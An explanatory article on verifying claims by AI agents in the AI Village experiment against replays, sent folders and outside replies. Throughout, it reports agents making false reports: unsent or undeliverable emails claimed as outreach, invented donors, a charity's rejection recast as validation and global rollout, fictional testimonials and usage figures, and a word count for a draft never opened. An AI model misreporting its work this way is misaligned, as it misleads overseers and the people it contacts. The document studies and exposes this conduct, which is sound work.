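# False reports of sent emails, finished documents and organized events in the AI Village

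## The AI Village and how to test a report against its records

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or organizing an event, using their own computers and a group chat. It began in April 2025, and anyone can watch it live or replay earlier days on its website. The agents have repeatedly reported work they had not done. During a contest to sell merchandise in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and that its online store had landing pages on Instagram and Google. A fan then emailed the agent to point out that none of this had happened, according to *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an article by Shoshannah Tekofsky that the Village's staff published in November 2025.

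Outsiders can make such corrections because the Village publishes nearly everything its agents do. Using these records well requires knowing something about how the experiment works and which parts of the material come from the agents themselves.

### Who runs the Village, and what an agent has

Sage, a small American nonprofit, runs the Village through AI Digest, its project for explaining AI to the public. The idea came partly from a donor who wrote *My pitch for the AI Village* and proposed the Village to Sage in August 2024. In mid-2025 three people were running the experiment, including Tekofsky and Adam Binksmith, who between them wrote most of the staff's published accounts.

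The Village numbers its days from 2 April 2025 (Day 1). The first four agents were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They worked two hours each weekday. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, and they raised $1,984. After that, the staff set a new goal every one to four weeks and added models as developers released them. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 19 models and 16 goals by the end of December 2025. The goals included a live event for a story the agents had written, the merchandise contest, a week of computer games, an experiment on human subjects, a campaign against global poverty and a daily puzzle game.

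The experiment has grown a good deal since. The figures below for 2025 come from Tekofsky, and those for June 2026 from Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. The later head count comes from *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a staff article from the end of that summer. The eight-hour day comes from *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), an essay by Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs.

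| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 10, then 11 | 4–5 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 |
| Late summer 2026 | 27, plus 11 in a side Village open to humans | 8 |

The Village was still running in December 2026. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* page shows a memory file from 4 December, and in the weeks before that the agents were compiling a census of other AI agents active on public websites.

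In the Village, an agent is one running copy of a model. Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, a Google Workspace account (which includes Gmail and Google Docs), an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and access to the group chat. The model operates its computer in a loop. The Village's server sends it a prompt, and the model responds with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a line of typing. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt. An email that a person would write and send in a minute can therefore take an agent dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong.

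According to Binksmith, the prompt contains the staff's instructions, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages, and the agent's own recent actions and thoughts. It does not include the other agents' screens, so an agent knows only what its teammates write in the chat about their work, unless it opens the document or website.

The memory file holds the agent's notes about its own past. After every 40 actions or so, the system invites the agent to add whatever it wants to keep, then starts a new session with the enlarged notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. According to Kozobarich, an agent can check its action log within a session when something looks wrong. After several rounds of shortening, however, only the conclusion is left, perhaps a line that it "checked the document thoroughly", without the doubts or details behind it. In the next session, the agent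 treats that line as fact. Agents can also ask a search tool about past days, but another AI bases the answers on the chat transcript, so they can repeat a false announcement made in the chat.

Most of the reports in question are session recaps, the messages in which an agent tells the group chat what it did during a session of computer use. A typical recap opens with the agent's name and the session's start and end times, then lists what the agent finished, what it found and what it plans to do next. Teammates plan around these messages and copy them into their own notes.

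Human viewers could also write in the chat in the early months. They helped stuck agents, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The staff's accounts differ on when this ended. Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky writes that the staff closed it midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July. Someone checking an episode from that summer can therefore look in the chat log for a human who prompted or corrected the agent. After the chat closed, outsiders could still reach the agents by email or through comments on their blogs.

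It has become harder for the agents to contact strangers. In December 2025, after complaints, the staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. By June 2026, agents had to get staff approval for the recipient and content before writing to a stranger, though they could reply to people who had written to them first.

### What counts as a false report

A false report is an agent's statement that it did something, that something exists or that an arrangement is in place, when the record shows otherwise. The record is any evidence that does not depend on the agent's word, such as replays of its screen, sent folders, files, form responses and replies from outsiders.

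This definition applies regardless of motive, so an agent that misread its screen and an agent that made up a figure have both made a false report. It excludes plans and promises, however unlikely they are to come true. It also excludes claims that can't be checked against any record. Those are unconfirmed, which is a weaker finding than false. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, in which someone wrongly judges a true report to be false. Agents have raised false alarms about their own work.

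A single sentence in a recap often bundles several claims, and some of them can be true while others are not. "I promoted our tool to fifty charities" implies that the agent sent the messages, that charities received them, that the tool exists, and perhaps that somebody took an interest. Four questions separate these:

1. **Did the agent take the action?** Claude 3.7 Sonnet's store emails fail here, since it never sent them.
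2. **Did the action reach its target?** In the autumn of 2025 four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. They had invented most of the addresses, and Tekofsky found that only a few dozen messages reached a person. A copy in the sent folder proves that the agent clicked Send. It does not prove that anyone received the message.
3. **Does the product exist, and does it work as described?** The gap can be tiny. Claude Opus 4.8 spent part of the autumn of 2026 publishing poems and put its total at 4,634; it later conceded, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* page, that only 4,631 of the texts were distinct. It can also be total, as with a web page that has buttons but no working functions behind them.
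4. **Did the stated result follow?** One charity turned down the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its teammates that the charity had declined the tool but also "validated" it.

A reader who has confirmed the first point tends to assume the rest, and an agent can do the same, but each point needs its own evidence. A replay alone can settle the first point but seldom the fourth, which usually depends on somebody outside the Village.

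### Which evidence to trust over which

The first records to check are replays and the state of outside systems. The Village's website lets a viewer open any moment by day and time and see what was on an agent's screen. For larger questions, researchers can apply for AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a nearly complete export with about 37,000 sessions of computer use, 1.14 million individual turns, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. Most turns include the agent's action, its own messages and a screenshot. The guide to the data advises researchers to treat "an agent's narration as a claim, not ground truth" and to check the screenshots. It also lists dated changes to the prompts and tools, which matters when comparing an agent's conduct in different months.

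The replays do not include screenshots of everything. The staff replaced a small number because they contained personal information. The agent DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images and works only through typed commands, so a checker has to read its commands and their output instead of screenshots.

Replays can expose mistaken denials as well as false boasts. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 found messages in its own account about a play-money loan, did not remember writing them and suspected an impostor. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a viewer, floomf2653, went through the replays and found the previous afternoon's session in which the agent had sent them. The viewer cautioned that the times in the links might be off, since it is hard to pause a replay at exactly the right moment. The identification does not depend on the exact time, because the replay shows the agent sending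 the messages.

A screenshot shows only what one program displayed, and an agent can misread it. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 answered a reader's comment on its blog, after which a teammate announced that no such comment existed. Opus 4.5 checked, saw an empty reply form and concluded that it had imagined its answer. It wrote another, then opened the main page of the post and found both replies there. The published page was better evidence than either agent's account or the empty reply form.

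The record must also be relevant to the claim being tested. Kozobarich describes a case in which agents spent a day searching for a document that had never existed. When humans told them this, the agents pointed to their logs. The logs were authentic, but they showed only that the agents had searched.

Staff who write reports on the Village can see everything in the record and often reproduce the screens they discuss. They also choose what to write about, and Binksmith acknowledges that they report only a fraction of what happens. Their conclusions can change with further work. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the staff had not seen an agent state an intent to lie and then do it, but a later review of 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries (shortened versions of the models' reasoning) found 64 cases of stated intent to fabricate. A staff report is good evidence that an episode took place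 but much weaker evidence of how often such episodes happen. Tekofsky herself calls the Village's findings existence proofs, not controlled measurements.

The summaries of goals and agents on the Village's website are much less reliable than these sources. In AI Digest's timeline for 2025, each goal has a short account by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a notice that it "might contain inaccuracies". The agents' own pages have carried the same notice. According to the dataset's guide, the model that writes the summaries does not see inside the computer sessions. It works from what the agents announced, so some summaries repeat a false claim as fact. Summaries can also leave out things that did happen. According to the timeline's entry on the poverty campaign, the agents emailed more than 50 charities and received "zero responses", but Tekofsky found that one charity, Heifer International, had answered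 two of them with rejections. The summaries are useful for finding the right week, but the replay is needed to establish whether an event occurred.

The agents' pages also give counts that software can produce from the log without interpreting it. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* page, for example, lists 2,206 messages, 712 computer sessions and 6,146 computer actions over 48 days. These counts measure activity, and an agent can take many actions without finishing anything.

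The agent's own recap comes last because it comes from the same model that did the work, with the same notes and the same view of the screen. Whatever misled the agent at the time will usually make the recap wrong too. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which covers the agent's work up to late November 2026, notes that this agent's errors are mostly in what it recalls from memory and seldom in what it measures, and that re-reading the source corrects them. A recap that cites a fresh count or a file the agent has just opened therefore deserves more credit than one that cites an earlier note. Exact figures can still be unreliable. During the census, Claude Opus 4.5 admitted that several of its timestamps were "rounded/manual". But a detailed recap gives readers something specific to look for in the record.

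### A confirmed email: the message to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers by email, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. Pike was furious and posted the email online. The software developer Simon Willison then investigated how it came to be sent, and published his method and findings in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025).

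Willison could not easily find the episode in the replay viewer, but he noticed that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts in the background. He used a command-line tool of his own to open the replay page, wait ten seconds for everything to load, and save every request and response to an archive file. He searched the archive's text and found Pike's name. Willison then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reconstruct the sequence of events.

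That last step could have introduced another unreliable account of events. Willison guarded against this by asking for a file of the exact original entries relevant to the email, and then for a script to convert that file into readable text. The result was the Village's entries with their original times, which another person could compare with the source.

Four entries, all from the space of six minutes, trace the email:

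- **18:37:38 UTC.** The agent had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a trick that reveals the author's email. It had typed the address into a new message. Its session had ended there, and it reported that it had not sent the email.
- **18:39:29.** It had typed the subject line but not the body. Again it reported the email as unsent. It noted that it still had to see the number of messages in its sent folder rise from 58 to 59, a check that it called "Law M".
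- **18:42:26.** It had typed the body with a tool that simulates a keyboard, but it had not confirmed on a screenshot that the text had appeared. It had not clicked Send, and the folder still held 58 messages.
- **18:43:34.** It announced that the email was complete. It had clicked Send, Gmail had displayed a "Message sent" notice, the folder had gone from 58 to 59, and the new message stood at the top with the time 10:43 a.m.

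The agent's recaps are unusually careful. It reported three times that the job was unfinished, and it said which parts it had not verified. But the folder count in the recaps is still only the agent's account of the folder. If Willison had found nothing else, they would have shown only that the email was very probably sent.

Pike's own copy shows that the email arrived. It has the subject line that the agent had reported, and its text covers the achievements listed in the final recap, including Plan 9, the two text editors and the books with Brian Kernighan. Pike's screenshot shows it arriving at 5:43 a.m. The agent's time was 10:43 a.m. Pacific, or 18:43 UTC. The two times match to the minute if Pike's mailbox was eleven hours ahead of UTC, as Sydney is in December.

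Two day numbers in the story do not match. Willison loaded the replay page for Day 265, while the agent's recap correctly places Christmas on Day 268. The dates in AI Digest's timeline fit a count of every calendar day from 2 April, including the weekends when the agents do not work, which makes 25 December Day 268. The dataset's guide treats the timestamps as authoritative, and anyone who looks up an episode by its day number should check it against the date.

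On the four questions, the agent took the action, the message reached its target, and the email existed with the content that the agent described. The only result reported in the recap was that "Act #3" was complete. That is true if it means that the agent sent a thank-you note. The best available evidence, Pike's reply that he could not remember when he had last been this angry, suggests that it is false if it means that the agent did him a kindness.

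Willison's article has weaker evidence for other thank-you notes from the same exercise. It includes a replay frame showing a message in Gmail from GPT-5.2 to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers. The frame shows that the message was sent, but not whether anyone at the Carpentries received it. The final recap about Pike also lists emails to the programmers Anders Hejlsberg, at 10:14 a.m., and Guido van Rossum, at 10:28. Willison inferred that both men had received one. He may well be right, given how accurate the agent was about Pike, but the agent's own report is the only evidence in his article for those two emails.

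## Reports of emails sent and outreach done

An agent that reports having contacted people can be wrong in three ways. It may never have sent the message, it may have sent it to an address where nobody reads mail, or it may have told the recipient something untrue. In the third case, a recap such as "emailed twelve charities" is accurate, but the emails themselves contain the false report. A checker can find the first failure in the agent's sent folder and the second mostly in its inbox. The third takes more work because the checker has to find out whether the things the email describes are real.

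### Outreach that never took place

In the summer of 2025, a fan corrected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's claims about its online shop. Four agents were competing to make the most profit from merchandise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Japanese designs, priced its T-shirts at $14.99 and looked for influencers to promote them. According to Tekofsky, the fan disputed its claims about both the outreach emails and the shop's landing pages, where visitors arrive after clicking a link or an advertisement.

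Anyone can check the landing pages by opening them, but checking the emails requires looking inside the agent's account. Gmail saves unfinished messages as drafts, so if a session ends just before the agent clicks Send, it leaves what looks like a complete email, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The last screenshot of such a session can easily be mistaken for proof that the email was sent. The evidence of sending is the "Message sent" notice and the new entry in the sent folder. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for both when it wrote to Rob Pike. In a replay, they appear in the last few actions of the session.

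Claude 3.7 Sonnet also set out to advertise. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the agent eventually discovered that its Google Ads campaign had never launched. A week into the contest, the agents had learned that they had no money for paid advertising, so anyone who knew the rules had reason to doubt the campaign from the start. The advertising account would have shown whether the campaign was running, how many people had seen it and what it had cost. Like an unsent email, a campaign that an agent has filled in but not launched reaches nobody, even though most of the work is done.

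The shop itself was real and made sales. When the contest ended, Binksmith reviewed the four agents' accounts with Printful, the company that printed and shipped their goods. His results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday*, show eight orders, $198 in revenue and $68 in profit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These orders are weak evidence that the outreach took place, because orders could evidently arrive without successful promotion. The agent o3 also had eight orders, although it believed it had none and had spent days failing to get a post past Reddit's automatic moderation. Some of the buyers were viewers of the Village who already knew about the shops.

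The first invented outreach in the Village came earlier, in April 2025, and did not involve email. During the charity fundraiser, Binksmith asked OpenAI's model o1 about its strategy and the "major donors" it had mentioned, who did not exist. AI Digest's *o1* quotes the agent's reply, which described a family foundation with an interest in global health and "three key philanthropic individuals" who had supported the chosen charity, Helen Keller International. When people in the chat became sceptical, o1 answered that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny" who the donors were.

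The second answer did more damage than the first because it withdrew the only details that could have been checked. Anyone could have tested a claim about four named donors by writing to them. Instead, o1 appealed to confidentiality, which sounds responsible because professional fundraisers do keep donors' names private.

The excuse is much weaker coming from an agent, however. A human fundraiser might have met a donor over lunch and left no trace in any email account, but everything o1 did passed through its computer or the group chat, and the Village recorded both. If o1 had been in touch with three philanthropists and a foundation, the recordings would show it writing to them or reading something from them. The amount raised didn't support the story either. The agent's notes from mid-April put the total at $400, against a target of $7,000. They do mention a possible backer, a viewer called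 ConvincingLark, who had proposed to match donations up to $60.

The same agent, o1, was careful to report accurately on its emails. For six days it tried to send one press release with a PDF attached, and after each session it told the group that it had not sent the email. It got the recipient wrong, corrected the recipient but lost the subject line, or opened the window for inserting photos instead of the one for attaching files. When it tried to write to the Swiss newspaper Blick, the subject line kept ending up in the recipient field. On 15 April, near the end of its time in the Village, it opened a session to search quarantined mail for a bounce message connected with another press address.

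Honest reports about unsent emails would have been a poor guide to whether o1's donors were real. With the emails, the agent could see the unfinished message on its screen. When Binksmith asked about donors, it had no screen to check, and the question seemed to call for an impressive answer. An agent's good record on one kind of claim should not be a reason to trust it on another, especially when the first kind is about things it can see and the second is about relationships it says it has.

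### Messages that reached nobody

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble with email addresses from the start. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how the agent decided to thank the fundraiser's donors, because thanking donors tends to bring in further gifts. It did not have their addresses and never considered whether it could do the task without them. It wrote the whole email in Gmail and then made up an address. A human eventually had to explain that the address wasn't real and that debugging wouldn't help.

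The shop's influencer campaign had the same problem. According to AI Digest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that its outreach emails had bounced because it had sent them to "influencer.jp", which is not a real domain.

This account does not fully match the fan's. A bounced email was still sent, but the fan told the agent that the outreach had not happened. There may have been two batches of emails, or the fan may have meant that no influencer had heard from the shop, which would be true whether the emails bounced or were never sent. Tekofsky's version deserves more weight because it rests on the fan's own message. The other version comes from one of the machine-written summaries, which gets the shops' sales wrong. According to the summary, o3 made no sales and Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product, but Binksmith found eight orders for o3 and four for Gemini. The sent folder would show which version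 is right about the emails.

Other cases of imaginary recipients followed. In one, according to AI Digest, a list of 93 email contacts for an event never existed. The largest case involved four Claude agents (Sonnet 4.5, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) that were promoting their benefits tool and a daily word puzzle. They emailed charities at the end of October 2025 and games journalists, among others, between 10 and 14 November. A few dozen of the roughly 300 emails reached a person.

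If "a few dozen" means 24 to 60 messages, then 8 to 20 percent of the emails arrived, and 240 to 276 reached nobody. Even at 20 percent, anyone who read "we emailed the charity" in a recap and concluded that somebody there had seen the message would have been wrong four times out of five.

The staff's own description of the campaign changed. Their article appeared on 21 November 2025, and in the version Willison quoted a month later, the agents "sent about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists". The current version has "attempted to send" and adds the estimate of how many messages arrived. The earlier version did mention the invented addresses, and treated them as lucky because they protected people from the emails. But a reader who remembered only the number would have thought the emails reached 300 recipients.

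The new wording is also slightly ambiguous, because an "attempt to send" could mean an email that never left the drafts folder. When an agent emails an invented address, the precise description is that the agent sent the message and nobody received it.

The agents' own tallies are hard to reconcile with the staff's figures. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can*, the agents had contacted more than 50 organizations by the end of 28 October and had sent 60 to 70 emails or more by 30 October. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* gives 120 to 150 emails for the puzzle. These add up to roughly 180 to 220 emails, about 100 fewer than Tekofsky's figure, even though they cover every agent and hers covers only the four Claudes. The gap might come from follow-up messages and failed attempts, which would count as attempts but which an agent could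 easily leave out of its tally. Both AI Digest totals come from model-written summaries, so the staff's count is more reliable.

The disagreement about delivery is more revealing. During the puzzle campaign, the agents compared their results by type of recipient. Haiku 4.5 had written to healthcare organizations, mostly at addresses that began with "wellness@", and all 60 of its messages counted as delivered. Opus 4.1 had written to technology and gaming outlets, and 6 of its 29 messages bounced. From these figures the agents made an "Email Reliability Matrix" that ranked types of address by performance, with "wellness@" near the top.

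Taken at face value, the two batches add up to 83 delivered emails, which is already more than a few dozen and leaves out the rest of the puzzle campaign and all of the poverty campaign. The most likely explanation is that the agents counted every email that didn't bounce as delivered, while Tekofsky counted only those that reached a person. Many organizations run mail servers that accept anything sent to their domain, including mail for addresses that don't exist, and then discard it or leave it in a mailbox that nobody opens. Others reject spam without telling the sender. An agent that guesses a "wellness@" address at sixty hospitals may hear nothing back from any of them and still not know whether the addresses reach anyone.

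Although a bounce is good evidence that an email failed, the lack of one is weak evidence of delivery. Bounces can also take hours or days to arrive, and by then the agent has posted its recap and the number is in everyone's notes. AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, which follows the agent of that name up to November 2026, says that the agent habitually reports success before verifying it and that its status messages are the least reliable thing it produces. A perfect delivery score from this agent therefore deserves particular caution.

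The agents also had figures for clicks, which are closer to evidence of a human reader. They reported that 29 percent of the healthcare emails had led to a click on the link, against an industry norm of 1 to 5 percent. For 60 emails, that would be about 17 clicks. But the puzzle had only 25 visitors by the end of the campaign, and the agents attributed 45 to 57 percent of the traffic to email, or about 11 to 14 people across all types of recipient. The same person may have clicked twice, and security software that opens links in incoming mail to check them can also register as a click. The agents' data was also incomplete, because for part of the campaign the site had been stripping out the tags that showed where visitors came from. At most, one can conclude that a handful of people probably received a healthcare email and looked at the game.

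A reply is the best evidence that an email was delivered. In a later case, during the week of kindness in December 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote three guides for students who are also parents and sent them to 16 organizations. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* mentions that the agent received confirmations, including one from the president of the National Parents Union. That confirmation shows that the email arrived and that somebody read at least part of it, but not whether the organizations that didn't reply received or read theirs. Haiku 4.5 sent over a hundred notes of appreciation in the same week, though the number sent doesn't show how many people opened one.

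Even a reply needs checking, because an agent can be wrong about who wrote it. In 2026, Haiku 4.5 mistook its own GitHub comment for a response from an outside human.

### How two rejections became a global rollout

Most of the 300 emails contained factual errors, which was another problem with the few dozen that arrived. The best documented error began with the only charity that answered the agents.

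Opus 4.1 had built the benefits tool. Users answered questions about their situation, and the tool listed the programs they might qualify for, out of more than 15 in six countries. It more or less did what the agents promised. On 28 October, the agents turned to charities after Reddit blocked their attempts to post there. Two representatives of Heifer International, which works with poor farming families, wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5. Both explicitly turned the tool down. The one who wrote to Sonnet 4.5 said that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its procedure for selecting projects was complex.

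Opus 4.1 correctly understood the rejection. Sonnet 4.5 found the one it had received from Heifer encouraging, reasoning that Heifer had engaged with the outreach and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". The email didn't show this, since a charity can decline an unsolicited offer without opening the link, and most probably do.

Sonnet 4.5 then correctly told its teammates that Heifer had declined the tool, but wrongly added that Heifer had "validated" it and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The other agents adopted the claim of validation. According to AI Digest, by 29 October the agents were sending urgent follow-ups that cited Heifer as social proof and gave deadlines of "TODAY ONLY".

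From there each agent added something of its own. The table follows Tekofsky, who went through the emails one agent at a time.

| Agent | What it told the charities | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable"; Heifer had tested how fast it loaded; later, Heifer's Senior Director had tested it in person | A rejection. The speed test was real, but the agent o3 had run it |
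| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were about to start using it | Sonnet 4.5's announcement. The additional charities were invented |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had adopted the tool and had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" | The same announcement. The remark about addiction was invented |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At first a mixture of the rejection and the "social proof"; dozens of emails later, "Heifer International validated and deploying globally" | The announcement, plus a rejection in its own inbox |

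These false reports came from several kinds of mistake. Sonnet 4.5 started with a bad inference from a real email. Its claim to the charity GiveDirectly about loading speeds credited a real test to the wrong party. The claims about the Senior Director, the addiction programs and the additional charities were not based on any real event. An outside reader can't distinguish the claims that had some real basis from those that had none.

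The agents made matters worse by agreeing with one another. If somebody at a charity had compared emails from all four Claudes, four senders would have appeared to confirm that Heifer was using the tool, although all four were relying on one chat message from Sonnet 4.5. An agent in the Village that asked its teammates whether the endorsement was genuine could have been misled in the same way. The only way to check was to read the two emails from Heifer, which two agents had.

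Opus 4.1 was one of the two. The other agents had reason to believe Sonnet 4.5 because they had not seen the rejections. Opus 4.1 had read one, understood it correctly and had a note of it in its memory file next to the claim of social proof. It never compared the note with the claim, so having the evidence did not keep its emails accurate.

After the campaign, AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal repeated the claim on the Village's own website. The summary, written by another copy of Sonnet 4.5, said that Heifer sent a polite decline but "had at least reviewed the screener". This presented Sonnet 4.5's original inference as fact. A visitor who checked the agents' claim about Heifer against the summary would have found it partly confirmed.

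Sonnet 4.5 continued to have difficulty with second-hand information, including its own notes. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes an agent that compulsively tests other agents' work but keeps trusting notes that turn out to be false. In February 2026, Sonnet 4.5 recorded its "second major memory validation failure" after it looked for a draft described in its notes and could not find it.

Checking an endorsement like this requires finding the first document in which it could have appeared. In the Heifer case, that means reading two emails, which takes a few minutes. Recipients of the agents' pitches could not open those emails, but they could have asked Heifer.

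### Invented players for a word puzzle

The agents built Connections Daily, a copy of the *New York Times* game Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups. It went online on 6 November 2025, and four days later the agents began writing to games journalists, podcast hosts, healthcare organizations and schools. No misleading announcement from a teammate had prompted them in this case.

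Tekofsky found that most of the agents wrote about five to ten accurate emails before they began making false claims. Sonnet 4.5 was the exception and made one immediately, telling the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years", though the model had joined the Village only six weeks earlier, on 30 September.

The claims that followed were mostly about popularity:

- **Haiku 4.5** wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. It had been sending emails to such organizations that same week, so the people it was trying to interest may have turned into users in its next pitch.
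- **Opus 4.1** wrote that many teachers were "already using it as a daily warm-up activity".
- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** supplied testimonials from the teachers, all fictional, along with figures for how many people were playing. Its reasoning at that point names the kind of material the email needed, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", and no source for it.

AI Digest reports that the game had had 25 visitors in total by the end of the campaign, which contradicts nearly all of these claims. With so few visitors, some of whom came from the agents' own emails, the game was not in use at healthcare organizations nationwide or in many classrooms. The agents had access to these visitor statistics and discussed them at length in the chat, where they worried about how to measure the campaign, but they used other figures in their emails.

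The sent folder alone could not have exposed any of this. It would have confirmed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed a particular journalist, but not that the testimonials in the email were real. A useful check is to consider what record each factual statement in the email would have left if it were true. Players' visits would appear in the site's statistics, a teacher's praise should appear in a message from the teacher, and an organization that deployed the game to its staff would usually have a contact person.

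During the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 published many promotional articles on Telegraph, a site that lets anyone post a page instantly. In several of them, it claimed that customers were getting a mysterious 38.5 percent discount. Its competitor o3 went through the checkout in Opus 4's shop, found no discount and published an article saying so. Opus 4 carried on and treated o3's finding as part of the mystery.

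Because the drift began after five to ten emails, a supervisor would have learned far more from a sample taken at the end of a mailing than from one taken at the beginning. The natural check is to read and approve the first few messages, then let the rest go out. In the puzzle campaign, that would have caught Sonnet 4.5's claim about Wanderbots and very little else, because most of the falsehoods came later. In the poverty campaign, Opus 4.1 took dozens of emails to get from a confused account of Heifer's position to a claim of global deployment.

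The cause of the drift is less clear. Tekofsky calls it curious but doesn't explain it. An agent that writes many similar pitches can see its recent ones, so if one email exaggerates a claim, the next can start from the exaggerated version. That would explain the steady escalation, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's testimonials, since each quotation had to be invented separately.

### Seven emails each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

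In the same campaigns, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, while the four Claudes averaged about 75 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 wrote no outreach emails.

GPT-5 behaved much like the Claudes, repeating the claim about Heifer and making up endorsements. Tekofsky reasonably guesses that it might well have made wilder claims if it had written dozens of emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were polite and truthful, which helped earn it her informal title of most honest agent in the Village up to that time.

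Gemini's seven truthful emails don't clearly show that it was more honest than the Claudes, most of whose emails contained errors. If each email had an even chance of containing a falsehood, seven truthful ones in a row would occur less than once in a hundred tries, but the Claudes' errors were not spread evenly. In the puzzle campaign, most of the Claudes began to invent things only after five to ten emails, so several of them might have looked just as honest if they had stopped at seven. Gemini did better in the fairer comparisons with GPT-5, which also stopped at seven but had already invented endorsements by then, and with Sonnet 4.5, which was not truthful even at the start.

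Gemini may also have had fewer chances to go wrong. It called for the switch to emailing charities on 28 October, but its own email program froze that day. For the rest of the poverty campaign it tried to send mail through typed commands but couldn't get past the login and encryption settings, so most of its seven emails probably belong to the puzzle campaign. If so, it hardly ever wrote the sort of message in which the Heifer claim would have been useful, and its clean record is weak evidence of whether it would have believed Sonnet 4.5 as the others did.

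According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, however, the other agents later had to correct this agent repeatedly, in November 2026, for quotations that it had invented or attributed to the wrong source.

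## Reports of finished documents, tests and games

A report of finished work is usually easier to check than a report of a sent email, because the product should still exist. Someone can open it from an account other than the agent's, use it as intended, and check whether it has as many parts as the agent reported.

Checking work from another account matters because an agent can often see things that nobody else can. In August 2025 the agents made an online form for a project that collected environmental data. According to AI Digest's timeline, only o3 could open the form until a human found the right address two days later. Some of the agents then discovered that they couldn't type in its fields. o3 could have reported in good faith that the form worked if nobody else had checked it.

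A dead link doesn't prove that the document is missing. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, three agents made forms in September 2025 and teammates got a "404" (not found) error from every one. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky suspects that agents cut short or garble links when they shorten their memory files. Before calling such a report false, it is worth having the owner open the document and copy the address again, and checking that one is looking in the right place. *The Best Lack All Conviction* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had searched its own blog instead of Claude Opus 4.5's when it wrongly told Opus 4.5 that a reader's comment did not exist.

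### A word count for a draft nobody could find

OpenAI's o4-mini spent about three working hours in the Village in May 2025. It offered to share the draft of *Resonance*, an interactive science-fiction story the other agents were writing, and told the group that the story was "about 4,500 words" long. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), o4-mini had never opened the text it was describing, and nobody could find a draft in Google Drive, only fragments in several documents.

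Binksmith wrote in the chat, "o4-mini, I think you're making a bunch of stuff up." He added that a newcomer didn't have to know every answer, and that made-up answers would confuse the viewers and the other agents. AI Digest's *o4-mini* quotes the agent's apology for having "presented assumptions as facts". The agent had also given a second figure of 8,000 words with all the story's branches. It later admitted that it had no filename for the draft because its searches had not found one.

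A word count is convincing because people normally read it from the open document. The claim therefore implies that the agent has the document, and asking for the link tests that immediately. Asking about the plot would have been a poor test, because the agent was giving visitors detailed answers about the characters' powers and the branching plot while it still couldn't locate the text.

The correction reached o4-mini's memory file, which describes the job as consolidating fragments. o4-mini spent two later sessions searching for the fragments and merging them into a slide deck. The episode should be in the replay for 22 May (Day 51). The page about the story puts it on Day 48, but Binksmith's message mentions that o4-mini had joined that day, and the agent's own page gives its joining date as 22 May.

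In August 2025, o3 spent nearly all of a week looking for a spreadsheet that may never have existed. The agents' goal that week was to play games, but o3 believed it had worked on an "environment matrix" the week before and kept assuring the group that the sheet would appear "within the next screen or two", according to AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025). In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith concludes that the sheet probably never existed, since o3 did not find it in five days of searching. He is likely right, given o3's habit of filling gaps with made-up data, but the failed search is weak evidence because o3 struggles with scrollbars. The sheet's supposed title included the date 15 August, so the replay for that day would be a better place to look.

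### Claude Opus 4's benchmark tests

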